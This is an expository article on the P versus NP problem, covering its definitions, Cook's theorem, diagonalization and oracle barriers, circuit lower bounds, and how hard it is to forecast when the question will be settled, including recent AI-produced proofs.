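# The P versus NP problem and why its difficulty is hard to estimate

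## What P versus NP asks, and two meanings of "difficult"

The P versus NP problem is the central open question of theoretical computer science. People can quickly check a finished answer to many tasks that nobody knows how to solve quickly, such as completing a sudoku on a very large grid or finding a round trip through a list of cities that stays within a distance limit. If P equals NP, all of these tasks have fast methods that people have so far missed; if the two differ, many of them have none. Stephen Cook posed the question in its modern form in 1971. It was still open on 3 December 2026, when Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog, Computational Complexity, published the primer *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Since 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered US$1 million for an answer, with no time limit. Under the rules that MathWorld lists, it will consider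 a solution only after publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

### Checking and finding

*The Millennium Prize Problems* (Carlson, Jaffe and Wiles) includes the official description of the problem, written by Cook. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if there is a fixed number k such that, on every input of length n, it stops within n^k + k steps. The bound must hold even for the worst input of each length, however rare. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. Two examples are deciding whether a number is a perfect square and deciding whether a road network connects two towns.

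Aaronson (2017) explains in *P =? NP*, a survey for scientists outside the field, that the usual reason for drawing the line at polynomials is that they are the smallest class of functions that contains the linear ones and is closed under addition, multiplication and composition. Programmers can therefore chain a fixed number of fast algorithms and still have a fast one, and the choice of computer doesn't affect which problems are in P.

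NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. "Short" means that the certificate's length is at most a fixed power of the input's length. The name stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time" and comes from an older definition that uses machines with branching computations. Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checking algorithm can solve the problem without using the certificate. Nobody knows whether NP also contains problems outside P.

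The definition requires a certificate for "yes" answers but not for "no" answers. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives an example. On 18 March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. Anyone with the map data could add up the distances, so the route itself was a certificate that a round trip of that length existed. The question of whether a shorter one existed was not settled until 20 May 2004. The full computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer, because it had to rule out every possible shorter route.

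The standard example of an NP problem is SAT: given a logical formula, can one make it true by a suitable choice of true and false for its variables? In the version called 3-SAT, the formula is a list of clauses that must all hold, and each clause has at most three literals, a literal being a variable or its negation. Here is the formula from Cook's description, with new letters for the variables:

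(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (a or not b or d) and (not a or not c or not d)

Suppose someone proposes setting a and b to true and c and d to false. The first and third clauses hold because a is true, the second because b is true, and the fourth because c is false. Checking these four clauses is enough to verify that the assignment satisfies the formula, so the assignment is a certificate. Setting a and c to true and b to false fails the second clause, whatever the value of d.

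The naive way to find a satisfying assignment without help is to try them all. Four variables allow 2^4 = 16 assignments, nine of which satisfy this formula. With n variables there are 2^n. For n = 100 that is about 1.3 × 10^30, and a machine that tried a billion a second could need 40 trillion years. Checking a single assignment is still fast at that size. Only 1,293,600 different clauses on three distinct variables can be made from 100 variables, so even the longest such formula without repeated clauses takes fewer than four million lookups of a variable's value.

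The restriction to yes-or-no questions is less limiting than it seems, because a fast method for deciding whether a formula is satisfiable can also be used to find an assignment that satisfies it. We set the first variable to true, check whether the rest of the formula is still satisfiable, switch the variable to false if it isn't, and then do the same for the next variable. A formula with 100 variables takes about 100 checks.

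Reductions tie the problems in NP together. A reduction is a polynomial-time translation of one problem into another that turns every "yes" instance into a "yes" instance and every "no" into a "no". The Computational Complexity primer gives the example of finding a clique, a group of 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. The four-clause formula translates into a small problem of this kind with twelve people, one for each literal in each clause. Two people are friends if they come from different clauses and their literals do not contradict each other, as a and "not a" would. Four mutual friends then represent one literal from each clause that can all be true together, so such a group exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The assignment above yields the group a, b, a again, and "not c". A fast method for finding cliques would therefore also give a fast method for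 3-SAT.

A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP reduces to it. Surprisingly, such problems exist. Cook proved in 1971 that SAT is one, and Leonid Levin proved it independently. For any checker and any input, the proof constructs a formula that describes the checker's run step by step, with the bits of the unknown certificate as variables. The formula can be satisfied exactly when some certificate passes the check. 3-SAT, the clique problem, and thousands of problems in scheduling and routing are also NP-complete. A fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, and a proof that 3-SAT has no fast algorithm would establish P ≠ NP.

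### Circuits and lower bounds

Much of the work on the problem deals with circuits instead of programs. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of AND, OR and NOT gates that computes one output bit from n input bits. Its size is its number of gates. Each circuit takes a fixed number of inputs, so solving SAT requires a family of circuits, one for each input length.

A lower bound is a proof that no algorithm or circuit of a given kind can solve a problem with less than a stated amount of resources. Some lower bounds are easy to prove. For example, if a circuit's output depends on all n inputs and each gate joins at most two wires into one, the circuit needs at least n − 1 gates. For P versus NP, the bound would have to be superpolynomial, which means that the necessary size eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, even n^100.

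Such a bound for SAT would prove P ≠ NP by showing that SAT has no polynomial-size circuits. If P equaled NP, SAT would have a polynomial-time algorithm, and any such algorithm can be converted into polynomial-size circuits, one for each input length, by laying out the steps of the computation as layers of gates.

The converse may fail, because SAT might have small circuits even if P ≠ NP. The circuits in a family can have unrelated designs for different input lengths, and Aaronson points out that small families of this sort can even solve a version of the halting problem (whether a given program ever stops), which no algorithm can solve. As far as anyone knows, a circuit lower bound would therefore be a stronger result than P ≠ NP, but most of the techniques researchers have explored would prove one if they worked.

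### Hard to compute, hard to prove

"Difficult" has two meanings here. Computational difficulty is how many steps a computer needs to solve SAT as the formulas grow. Proof difficulty is how much work people or machines need to prove a theorem about that number. The question of how hard P versus NP is, and how far off an answer is, concerns proof difficulty.

A problem can be difficult in one sense without being difficult in the other. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, yet Alan Turing proved this in the 1930s with what Cook calls a simple diagonal argument. Testing whether a number is prime is computationally easy, but mathematicians worked for decades before Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena proved in 2002 that it is in P.

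The figure of 1.3 × 10^30 assignments also doesn't prove that 3-SAT is hard, because an algorithm need not spend a step on rejecting each one. Aaronson points out that if this were necessary, it would also be necessary for 2-SAT, where each clause has two literals, yet 2-SAT has an algorithm that runs in linear time. 3-SAT doesn't need 2^n steps either. A randomized algorithm that Schöning published in 1999 takes about (4/3)^n steps, which is roughly 3 × 10^12 for n = 100. That is still exponential growth, and a proof of P ≠ NP would have to show why shortcuts can save this much but cannot reach polynomial time. Aaronson thinks the proof is hard to find mainly because people keep finding clever ways to avoid brute-force search, and these are about as varied as mathematics itself.

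Michael Sipser of MIT, who spent years on the problem in the 1980s, told Quanta Magazine, "There's no road map." Aaronson wrote in 2017 that he knew of no progress towards estimating how long a solution would take. He added that the same was true of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1900, when mathematicians were already laying the foundations of the number theory that Andrew Wiles later used to prove it.

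Anyone estimating the problem's difficulty has to choose a measure, such as the number of years until a proof, the effort in researcher-years or machine-hours, or the number of ideas still missing. These measures would rise and fall together if a constant workforce produced ideas at a constant rate, but there is little reason to expect that.

Calendar time is the easiest of them to state and probably the least stable. The Unique Games Conjecture says that certain problems are hard to solve even approximately. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, lists his guesses about when it would be proved. In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, and in 2016 he expected one by 2026. In January 2026 he guessed another ten to twenty years. Seven months later, OpenAI released a set of AI-produced papers that included a proof. Gasarch counts the conjecture as proved, though he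 expects that people will need time to read the released proofs and fix them where necessary. His last forecast was too long because an AI did the searching, not because mathematicians in January were missing fewer ideas than he assumed.

A problem can also need a new idea rather than more effort. *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026) describes the problem of finding the fewest colours for the plane such that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. For nearly 70 years mathematicians knew only that the number lies between 4 and 7. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey raised the lower limit to 5 with a network of 1,581 points, which others later cut to 509. When Gasarch heard that OpenAI had raised it to 6, he assumed it had done so with a clever search for a larger network. The proof instead shows that any colouring with five colours would yield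 one that is "measurable" in a weak sense (roughly, one whose colour regions have a well-defined area), and then that no such colouring exists. OpenAI also released the proof in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify. Gasarch takes the result as a clear case of search having reached its limits, and if he is right, more time spent searching would have helped very little.

The same case shows why ideas are hard to count. Measurable colourings were not new, and Falconer had already used them to prove a weaker result. The new parts were a looser version of that notion and a way to get from it to all colourings. There is no agreed unit for counting ideas, so this could count as one missing idea, two, or half of one.

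### What would count as an answer

A forecast also needs to specify the event, and P versus NP could end in several quite different ways.

Most complexity theorists expect a proof of P ≠ NP, but it would have little practical effect. It would not show that encryption is safe. P ≠ NP guarantees only that some instances of an NP problem are hard, whereas a cipher needs a problem that is hard on typical instances and for which the user can generate hard instances together with their solutions. Aaronson treats the existence of problems with each of these properties as a stronger conjecture that nobody has derived from P ≠ NP.

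The dramatic outcome would be a usable algorithm. According to Cook, an algorithm that solved 3-SAT in n^2 steps could factor 200-digit numbers in a few minutes, which would break much of the encryption on the internet. It would also remove most of the difficulty of finding proofs. Whether a statement has a formal proof of at most n symbols is an NP problem, so a computer could find any proof of reasonable length, perhaps including those for the other Clay problems. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) states in its summary that "everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets" is at risk if AI solves P versus NP. This is accurate if the solution is a usable algorithm but misleading for the other possible outcomes.

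P could equal NP through an algorithm whose exponent is too large for practical use. A program that takes n^100 steps needs 10^100 steps on an input of length 10. The Facebook example has the same problem, since trying every group of exactly 300 is a polynomial-time method with an exponent of 300. The clique problem is NP-complete only when the size of the group is part of the input. A proof that P equals NP based on an algorithm with such a large exponent would settle the formal question, but NP-complete problems would remain impractical to solve, at least for a while. Aaronson notes that when the first polynomial-time algorithm for a problem takes n^6 or n^10 steps, later work often lowers the exponent.

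A proof of P = NP might also give no practical method. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour's work on graphs provides precedents. For each number k, their theory guarantees that there is a fast test of whether a network can be drawn without crossings on a sphere with k handles. The test relies on a finite list of forbidden patterns, but nobody knows how to find that list for a given k. Donald Knuth has speculated that P = NP will turn out to be provable in this way.

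Even then, people would already have an algorithm, Levin's universal search. It lists all possible programs in order of length. In round t, it runs the first t programs for t steps each on the given formula. Whenever a program prints an assignment, the search checks it against the clauses and stops if it satisfies them all.

Now suppose P = NP. Then some program on the list, say number i, finds a satisfying assignment whenever one exists, within p(n) steps for some polynomial p. The search must end by round T, where T is the larger of i and p(n). Round t takes about t^2 steps, so T rounds take about T^3/3 steps, plus the checks, which are quick. Since i does not grow with the formula, the total is polynomial in n.

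So anyone can already write a program that, if P = NP, runs in polynomial time on satisfiable formulas. The program is still useless, because on an unsatisfiable formula no assignment passes the check and it never stops. Nobody knows how many rounds it must run before it is safe to give up. The number i may also be enormous. If the shortest good program is 1,000 bits long, about 10^301 others may precede it on the list, and the search would need that many rounds before it first ran the good one.

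Finally, the usual axioms of mathematics might not decide the question. In that case, either SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm and nobody can prove this from those axioms, or it has one and nobody can prove from them that the algorithm is both correct and fast enough. P ≠ NP would still be either true or false, because it means that for every program and every k, there is some formula, of length n, on which the program gives a wrong answer or takes more than n^k + k steps. Aaronson surveyed this possibility in *Is P Versus NP Formally Independent?* in 2003 but, as he later observed, gave no opinion on its likelihood. By 2017 he thought it unlikely. As far as he knows, the known independence results fall into five types, including statements about formal systems and statements about infinite sets, and P versus NP belongs to none of them. He also cites a theorem of Ben-David and Halevi about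 the techniques logicians have used to show that certain truths about whole numbers cannot be proved in elementary arithmetic. If those techniques worked for P ≠ NP, then for infinitely many input lengths NP-complete problems would have algorithms whose exponent grows so slowly that it stays in single digits for any input a computer could store.

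## 1956 to 1979: the question is posed and the first proof method fails

In private letters written about fifteen years before Cook's 1971 paper, two mathematicians came close to posing the P versus NP question, and they leaned toward opposite answers.

On 20 March 1956, the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann about a machine that decides whether a formula has a proof of n symbols. He asked how fast the number of steps must grow with n for the best possible machine. If it needed only about n or n^2 steps, Gödel wrote, machines could replace a mathematician's mental effort on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. He considered such slow growth "totally within the realm of possibility", in the translation printed in *The History and Status of the P versus NP Question* (Sipser, 1992). The only lower bound he could derive was proportional to n, and he knew of finite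 problems where a clever method had cut N steps of trial and error to about log N.

Urquhart (2014), in *Von Neumann, Gödel and Complexity Theory*, thinks Gödel's question to von Neumann can be seen as the first formulation of P versus NP. Johnson (2012), in *A Brief History of NP-Completeness, 1954–2012*, is more cautious, because Gödel asked about n and n^2, not polynomials in general. Nobody knows whether von Neumann replied. The letter became public only in 1989, too late to influence the people who posed the question again in 1971.

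The other letter-writer was John Nash, later a Nobel laureate in economics, who wrote to the US National Security Agency about ciphers in 1955. He conjectured that for almost all sufficiently complex ciphers, finding the key takes time exponential in its length, which would imply P ≠ NP. According to Johnson, Nash said he couldn't prove this and did not expect anyone to, even if it was true. This may be the earliest estimate of how hard P ≠ NP would be to prove. After the agency released the letters in 2012, researchers found that the cipher Nash had proposed was easy to break.

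Jack Edmonds was the first to discuss the issue clearly in the Western literature. In 1965 he published a fast algorithm for maximum matching, the problem of pairing off as many points of a network as possible along its links. Trying every pairing also solves the problem, so Edmonds had to explain why his algorithm counted as a result. He called an algorithm "good" if its difficulty grows only algebraically with the size of the network, which is essentially the modern definition of P. In another paper from that year he imagined a supervisor who asks an assistant for a solution and information that proves it correct. This information is close to what we now call a certificate. Finding it may take the assistant enormous work, but the supervisor can check it easily.

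### Cook's theorem

In *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (1971), Cook proved that every problem in NP reduces to SAT. He did this by writing the entire run of a machine as one formula.

The checker for any problem in NP can be treated as a Turing machine, a device with a finite number of internal states, a tape of squares that hold one symbol each, and a head that reads and rewrites one square per step. If the checker stops within T steps, where T is polynomial in the length of the input, the head can't get past square T. A table with T rows (one per step) and T columns (one per square) can therefore hold the whole run.

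The formula has a variable for each statement of the form "square s holds symbol x at step t", "the machine is in state q at step t" and "the head is on square s at step t". Its clauses then require the following:

- At every step, the machine is in exactly one state, the head is on exactly one square, and each square holds exactly one symbol.
- The first row contains the input. The squares for the certificate stay free. (In Cook's own version the freedom comes from a machine with branching moves.)
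- Each row follows from the previous one by the machine's rules.
- The machine accepts at some step.

A typical clause of the third kind covers a machine that must go from state 5 to state 8 when it reads a 1:

(not "state 5 at step t" or not "head on s at step t" or not "1 on s at step t" or "state 8 at step t + 1")

An assignment that satisfies every clause encodes a completed table of an accepting run, including the certificate. For large T, most of the formula consists of clauses that forbid the head from being on two squares at once. There is one such clause for each pair of squares at each step, so there are fewer than T^3/2 of them. Since T is polynomial in the input length, the size of the formula is too.

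Splitting long clauses with extra variables converts SAT to 3-SAT. For example, (a or b or c or d) becomes (a or b or z) and (not z or c or d). Some value of z makes both new clauses true exactly when the old clause is true.

Cook offered no lower bound for SAT. He thought it was worth "considerable effort" to prove that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, and he expected such a proof to be a major breakthrough.

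### Levin and Karp

Leonid Levin was a doctoral student in Moscow who worked in a Soviet tradition of research on *perebor*, or exhaustive search. In 1959 Sergey Yablonski, who worked in the same tradition, had prematurely announced a proof that *perebor* is unavoidable in finding the smallest circuit for a given function. His main theorem doesn't use the notion of an algorithm, and Sipser concludes that it didn't prove the claim in the modern sense. Levin found his version of NP-completeness in 1971 and submitted it in June 1972. It appeared in 1973 as a two-page paper that lists six complete problems and omits all the proofs.

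By then Richard Karp had made the subject famous. His *Reducibility among Combinatorial Problems* (1972) showed that many classic packing, routing and scheduling problems are NP-complete. It lists 21 problems, of which Johnson counts 19 as new. Edmonds had suspected that matching was a special case because each link joins exactly two points. Karp's list supports this, since it includes a version of matching with triples.

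Karp (2010), introducing a reprint of *Reducibility Among Combinatorial Problems*, recalled that most of the reductions were easy to find. He was frustrated that he could not classify three other problems: linear programming, testing whether a number is prime, and testing whether two networks have the same structure. The first two later turned out to be in P, so a long record of failed attempts did not always mean a problem was hard.

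Karp's theorems made P ≠ NP more believable because they showed that people in separate fields who had looked for fast algorithms for these problems had all been failing at the same task. But this evidence gave nobody a way to prove a lower bound. At the IBM conference where Karp presented the paper, John Hopcroft pointed out that, for all anyone knew, every problem in NP could be solved in linear time. He called it "reasonably safe" to conjecture that in the next five years nobody would prove that any of the complete problems needed more than quadratic time. Johnson found that nobody had proved this forty years later.

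### Diagonalization

There was one well-developed method for proving that some problems need a lot of time. Diagonalization constructs a problem on which every fast program gives at least one wrong answer. It does so through a program, here called D, whose input is the text of some program M followed by any number of filler zeros. If the whole input has length n, D works as follows:

1. It sets a timer to 2^n steps.
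2. It simulates M, step by step, on this same input, including the filler.
3. If M stops before the timer runs out, D gives the opposite of M's answer. Otherwise D answers "no".

D always stops after roughly 2^n steps, so the problem it solves takes at most exponential time. Suppose a polynomial-time program M solves the same problem. Simulating M takes somewhat longer than running it, but still fewer than 2^n steps once n is large enough, and we can make n as large as we like by adding filler to the input. Even if M takes n^100 steps, an input of length 1,100 leaves plenty of room, since M needs about 10^304 steps and D can run for about 10^331. D therefore finishes the simulation and gives the opposite answer, so M is wrong on that input and doesn't solve the problem. This holds for every polynomial-time program, so the problem lies outside P.

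The method is named after the diagonal of a table with a row for each program and a column for each program's text. D reverses the entries on that diagonal, where each program takes its own text as input.

With the timer set to n^3, the same argument gives a problem that a program can solve in about n^3 steps but no program can solve in n^2. This generalizes to the time hierarchy theorem, which states that a sufficiently larger time limit always lets programs solve more problems. Sipser credits Michael Rabin in 1960, and Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns in 1965, with using this method to prove that solvable problems can be arbitrarily hard.

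D's problem is artificial, but in 1972 Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer used the theorem to prove that a natural problem is outside P. The problem is to decide whether two search patterns, written in a certain compact notation, match the same strings. They showed that every problem in a large class reduces to it. That class includes a problem already known from diagonalization to be outside P, so the natural problem is outside P too.

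This looks like a way to prove P ≠ NP. Cook had already done the second half by proving that SAT is complete for NP. The remaining step was to construct a problem in NP, however artificial, that every polynomial-time program answers incorrectly on at least one input.

The timer causes the difficulty, because D's problem is in NP only if its checker runs within n^k steps for one fixed k. But D has to disagree with every polynomial-time program, including those that take n^(k+1) steps, and the checker doesn't have time to finish simulating them. Filler doesn't help, because it lengthens M's run as well. Cook had already noted that the diagonal argument for the halting problem "apparently cannot be adapted" to SAT. It remained possible that a well-chosen certificate would let the checker confirm the result of a long run without repeating every step.

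### Two oracles

Baker, Gill and Solovay (1975), in *Relativizations of the P =? NP Question*, showed why this approach would need more than ordinary simulation. They gave machines an oracle, a fixed set of strings. A machine can write down any string and find out in one more step whether it is in the set. P^A and NP^A are the versions of P and NP in which every algorithm and checker can query an oracle A.

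The time hierarchy theorem remains true with any oracle, because whenever the simulated program makes a query, D makes the same query and continues with the answer. A proof that stays valid with any oracle is said to relativize. Baker and colleagues proved that P^A = NP^A for some oracle A, but P^B ≠ NP^B for another oracle B.

We can let A be a problem that is complete for polynomial space, the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. The course notes *CISC 462 — Lecture 28* use the problem of deciding whether a formula is true when it begins with a chain such as "for every x there is a y such that for every z". A machine without an oracle can solve any problem in NP^A in polynomial memory by trying the certificates one after another, reusing the same memory each time, and computing the oracle's answers directly. Since A is complete for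 polynomial space, a polynomial-time machine with access to A can translate the input of any such problem into an instance of A and solve it with one query. Certificates therefore add no power when A is available, and P^A = NP^A.

We need an oracle B that makes some problem impossible to solve in polynomial time without a certificate. The test problem is to decide whether B contains any string of the same length as the input. This problem is in NP^B for every B, because such a string is a certificate that one query can confirm. We then build B so that every polynomial-time machine that can query B gives the wrong answer on at least one input.

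List all polynomial-time machines with oracle access, the i-th of them limited to n^i + i steps. B starts out empty, and stage i deals with machine i:

1. Choose a length n greater than that of any string queried or added so far, and large enough that n^i + i is less than 2^n.
2. Run machine i on a string of n zeros, with B as it stands. Every query about a string of length n gets the answer "no".
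3. If the machine answers "yes", add nothing. B then has no string of length n, and the machine is wrong.
4. If it answers "no", add a string of length n that it did not query. The machine is wrong again.

Step 4 is always possible because there are 2^n strings of length n and the machine has too little time to query them all. For example, a machine limited to n^3 + 3 steps can query at most 1,003 of the 1,024 strings of length ten, which leaves at least 21 unqueried. Adding one of these to B doesn't change the run. Later stages use only strings too long for machine i to have queried on this input, so its answer stays wrong. Every polynomial-time machine therefore fails on some input, and P^B ≠ NP^B.

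A relativizing proof of P ≠ NP would also show that P^A ≠ NP^A, which is false, and a relativizing proof of P = NP would also show that P^B = NP^B, which is false too. A correct proof in either direction must therefore use some fact about ordinary computation that can fail when machines have an oracle. Step-by-step simulation works with every oracle, so it can't settle the question on its own.

A machine can learn about B only by querying one string at a time, so brute force is necessary. But a SAT formula is fully visible, and an algorithm can exploit its structure, as the fast algorithm for 2-SAT does. B is therefore not evidence that SAT is hard. Neither is Kurt Mehlhorn's result, cited in the paper, that P and NP differ for "most" oracles in a technical sense.

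The theorem also doesn't show that P versus NP is unprovable. Baker and colleagues wrote only that ordinary diagonalization seemed unlikely to be adequate and recommended studying specific, natural problems instead. Sipser described the argument against simulation as heuristic, because "step-by-step simulation" has no precise definition, and he pointed to proofs from around 1990 that do not relativize. Before those proofs appeared, many researchers had turned to circuits, and in 1979 Leslie Valiant introduced VP and VNP, algebraic counterparts of P and NP.

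The theorem was hard to use for estimating how long a proof would take. It eliminated the best-developed method, but nobody knew how many others there were or whether any would work.

### An ounce of gold

In the autumn of 1975, Sipser, then a graduate student at Berkeley, was confident enough to bet his fellow student Leonard Adleman an ounce of gold that the problem would be solved by the end of the century, according to Scientific American's *Searching for Easy Answers to Hard Computational Questions*. MIT Technology Review's *Is Encryption Doomed?*, which draws on interviews with both men, gives narrower terms, under which Sipser would win only if P was found unequal to NP. The Tech's *A Life Dedicated to Four Symbols* (2025) gives the same terms and adds that the proof had to be well accepted. The difference would have mattered only if someone had proved P = NP or shown that the usual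 axioms cannot settle the question.

Nobody did either. Sipser could have argued that the century ended on 1 January 2001, but he didn't, because no solution looked imminent. Early in 2000 he sent Adleman an American Gold Eagle coin, and Adleman confirmed to MIT Technology Review that he had received it.

Sipser had some reason to expect a proof within a decade or two. The problem was only a few years old and largely unexplored, so it didn't seem very hard, and he felt that he understood it in a way others did not. Adleman thought it was "just not ripe for any resolution". The journal had received the relativization paper in July 1973, before they made the bet, and Robert Solovay was a mathematician at Berkeley. It is unclear whether either student gave the result any weight.

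In Gasarch (2002), *The P=?NP Poll*, the mathematician Jeff Hirst remembers saying in the mid-1980s that the problem would be solved by 1990 "for sure". A few remembered predictions can't establish what the whole field believed, and people may be more likely to retell the ones that failed badly. Still, Sipser and Hirst both predicted a complete solution when no known method could produce one. Hopcroft's forecast was correct, but it was much easier to get right because he predicted only that a far weaker result would not appear within five years.

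## 1980 to 1997: lower bounds for restricted circuits, and why progress stopped

After the oracle results of 1975, many complexity theorists turned from programs to circuits. Researchers can analyze a circuit gate by gate, and such arguments need not relativize. In the 1980s these arguments worked well for restricted circuits, such as those with limited depth or no NOT gates. They have produced very little for unrestricted circuits, and a theorem from 1994 partly explains why.

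### Almost every function is hard

Claude Shannon showed by counting in 1949 that almost all functions need enormous circuits. A function of n bits is a table with 2^n rows and one output bit per row, so there are 2^(2^n) such functions, or 2^1,048,576 for n = 20.

There are far fewer small circuits than functions. Describing a circuit with 20 inputs and 10,000 gates takes two bits per gate for its type (AND, OR or NOT) and 14 bits for each of its two sources, since there are 10,020 possible sources and 2^14 is 16,384. That is 30 bits per gate, or 300,000 bits in total. So at most 2^300,000 functions of 20 bits have circuits with 10,000 gates or fewer, which is at most one function in 2^748,576. The same calculation for n inputs shows that most functions need on the order of 2^n/n gates.

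But the argument doesn't identify a single hard function. Hrubeš (2020) contrasts this easy, non-constructive proof with the major open problem of finding an explicit hard function, which for P versus NP means one in NP. One hard function is the first table, in alphabetical order, that no small circuit computes. But the obvious way to find that table requires going through all the small circuits, and nobody knows how to give short certificates for its entries.

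Gate elimination, in use since 1974, is the main technique for proving lower bounds on unrestricted circuits for explicit functions. Carmosino, Dang and Jackman (2026) describe how it works in *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination*. Setting one input of an AND gate to 0 makes its output 0, and setting it to 1 makes the output equal the other input. Either way, we can delete the gate, and sometimes the gates after it too. Take parity, the function that outputs 1 if an odd number of its n inputs are 1. We can always fix an input so that at least three AND or OR gates are removed, leaving a circuit for parity on n − 1 inputs or its negation. Repeating this until one input is left shows that parity needs at least 3(n − 1) gates, not counting NOT gates. That number is also sufficient, because three gates can compute the parity of two bits.

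The usual records are for circuits that allow every kind of two-input gate, including XOR, which computes the parity of two bits in one step. For these circuits, Larry Stockmeyer and Wolfgang Paul proved lower bounds of 2.5n in the 1970s, and Norbert Blum proved 3n in 1984. Find, Golovnev and colleagues (2015) proved a bound of (3 + 1/86)n, minus a lower-order term, in *A better-than-3n lower bound for the circuit complexity of an explicit function*. Li and Yang raised the coefficient to 3.1 in 2021. The latest record is from a 2026 preprint by Mishra and Santhanam, which first gave 3.5n. Yianni and Allahyar (2026) report in *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* that by November the preprint gave 4n − O(log n) for a function in P. If XOR gates are forbidden, the best bound is about 5n, from 2002.

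The bounds for 3-SAT itself are lower. Yianni and Allahyar proved that a circuit needs about (17/7)n gates to decide whether a formula is satisfiable, where n is the formula's length in bits under a certain encoding. The elementary bound for that encoding was n − 1. They also provide a Lean proof.

A proof of P ≠ NP along these lines would need a superpolynomial bound. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, notes that nobody has proved even a superlinear bound for a function in NP. Raising the coefficient from 3 to 4 still leaves the bound linear. Gate elimination may also be close to its limit. Carmosino and colleagues cite a theorem that one formal version of the method can't yield a bound above 5n, although some of the best known proofs fall outside that version.

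### Constant depth and random restrictions

A constant-depth circuit has at most d layers of gates, however long the input is. Each AND or OR gate may take any number of input wires. The layers alternate between AND and OR, and NOT gates appear only at the circuit's inputs and are not counted.

Parity is hard for two-layer circuits. Suppose an OR of AND gates computes the parity of n variables. If an AND gate outputs 1 on some input but doesn't read some variable, flipping that variable changes the parity but not the gate's output, so the circuit is wrong on one of the two inputs. Every AND gate that ever outputs 1 must therefore read all n variables, which means it outputs 1 on exactly one input. Parity equals 1 on 2^(n−1) inputs, so the circuit needs 2^(n−1) AND gates.

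In the early 1980s Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser (who had made the bet about the ounce of gold), and independently Miklós Ajtai, proved that no fixed depth allows polynomial-size circuits for parity. Andrew Yao and then Johan Håstad improved the bound to an exponential one. Håstad's proof of 1986 makes the circuit shallower one layer at a time:

1. Keep each variable free with a small probability p, and set all the others to 0 or 1 by coin flips. This is a random restriction.
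2. Consider the two layers nearest the inputs, and suppose they form ANDs of ORs. A single true literal makes an OR true, so a wide OR almost certainly becomes constant, while a narrow one keeps very few free variables.
3. Use Håstad's switching lemma. If each OR has at most k literals, then the restricted AND of ORs can be rewritten as an OR of ANDs with fewer than t literals each, except with probability at most (5pk)^t. For p = 1/(10k), this is 2^(−t). If t is slightly larger than the logarithm of the number of gates, some restriction works for all of them at once.
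4. The rewritten part now ends in an OR, and the layer above it consists of ORs too, so merge them. The circuit has lost a layer.
5. Repeat this until two layers are left, and then fix a few more variables to make the output constant.

*Two Structural Results for Low Degree Polynomials and Applications* (2014) restates a lemma that, for a circuit with n inputs, depth d and size s, some restriction makes the output constant and leaves n/(10(10 log s)^(d−2)) − log s variables free, with logarithms to base 2. With a million inputs, depth three and 2^90 gates, the first term is 1,000,000/9,000, or about 111, and subtracting 90 leaves 21 free variables. No such circuit can compute parity, because flipping any free variable changes the parity. In general, the lemma implies that parity needs roughly 2^(n^(1/(d−1))/10) gates, which is about 2^100 in this example.

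This is an exponential lower bound for an explicit function, but the function is easy. An ordinary circuit computes parity with 3(n − 1) gates by adding one bit at a time, and its depth grows with n. The theorem shows only that small circuits for parity need more than a fixed number of layers.

Researchers hoped to prove stronger constant-depth bounds for functions harder than parity. Valiant showed that if an explicit function needs more than 2^(cn/log log n) gates at depth three, for every constant c, then no linear-size circuits of logarithmic depth can compute it (Li and Zhong, 2026, *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness*). Finding such a function would give a new kind of result about circuits with ordinary two-input gates. Håstad's depth-three bound has only √n in the exponent, and for decades nobody improved that exponent by more than a constant factor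 for any explicit function.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced a lower bound whose exponent grows faster than √n. *What the Machine Invented*, a 2026 review of the company's release of AI-produced mathematics, describes the gain over √n in the stated theorem as an extremely slowly growing factor and lists the result as having a Lean proof. Chukhin soon improved the bound, and Li and Zhong then raised the exponent to a constant times √(n log n). For n = 1,000,000, ignoring constants, √n is 1,000 and √(n log n) is about 4,500, but n/log log n is about 230,000.

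The effect of the depth limit is even clearer for Clique, the problem of finding k mutual friends among n people. Exhaustive search takes close to n^k gates when k is small. Chukhin proved that constant-depth circuits can't do much better. They need n^(ck) gates, for some constant c > 0 that depends on the depth, even when k grows as a small power of n. Proving the same bound for circuits of any depth, with k growing without limit, would imply P ≠ NP.

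### Circuits without NOT gates

Adding friendships to a network never destroys a clique, so the output of the clique function never drops from 1 to 0 when an input rises from 0 to 1. Functions with this property can be computed by monotone circuits, which use only AND and OR gates. In 1985 Razborov proved that monotone circuits for clique need at least n^(c log n) gates for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of points in the network. This bound is superpolynomial, and clique, unlike parity, is NP-complete. Noga Alon and Ravi Boppana soon raised the bound to 2^(n^(1/3)), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, as Rao (2026) recounts.

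Razborov's method replaces the function computed at each gate with a crude approximation, a short list of small groups of points. The approximation outputs 1 if at least one of these groups is a clique, meaning that all its points are linked to one another. When a gate combines two lists, the new list may be too long, so the method shortens it by replacing several groups with the points they have in common. This causes errors on only a tiny share of a set of test networks. Some of these networks contain only one clique of the required size, and the others have very many links but no such clique. The approximation at the output gate is supposed to detect large cliques, but it is still a short list of small groups, and it is wrong on a large share of the test networks. Each gate adds only a few of those errors, so the circuit must have many gates.

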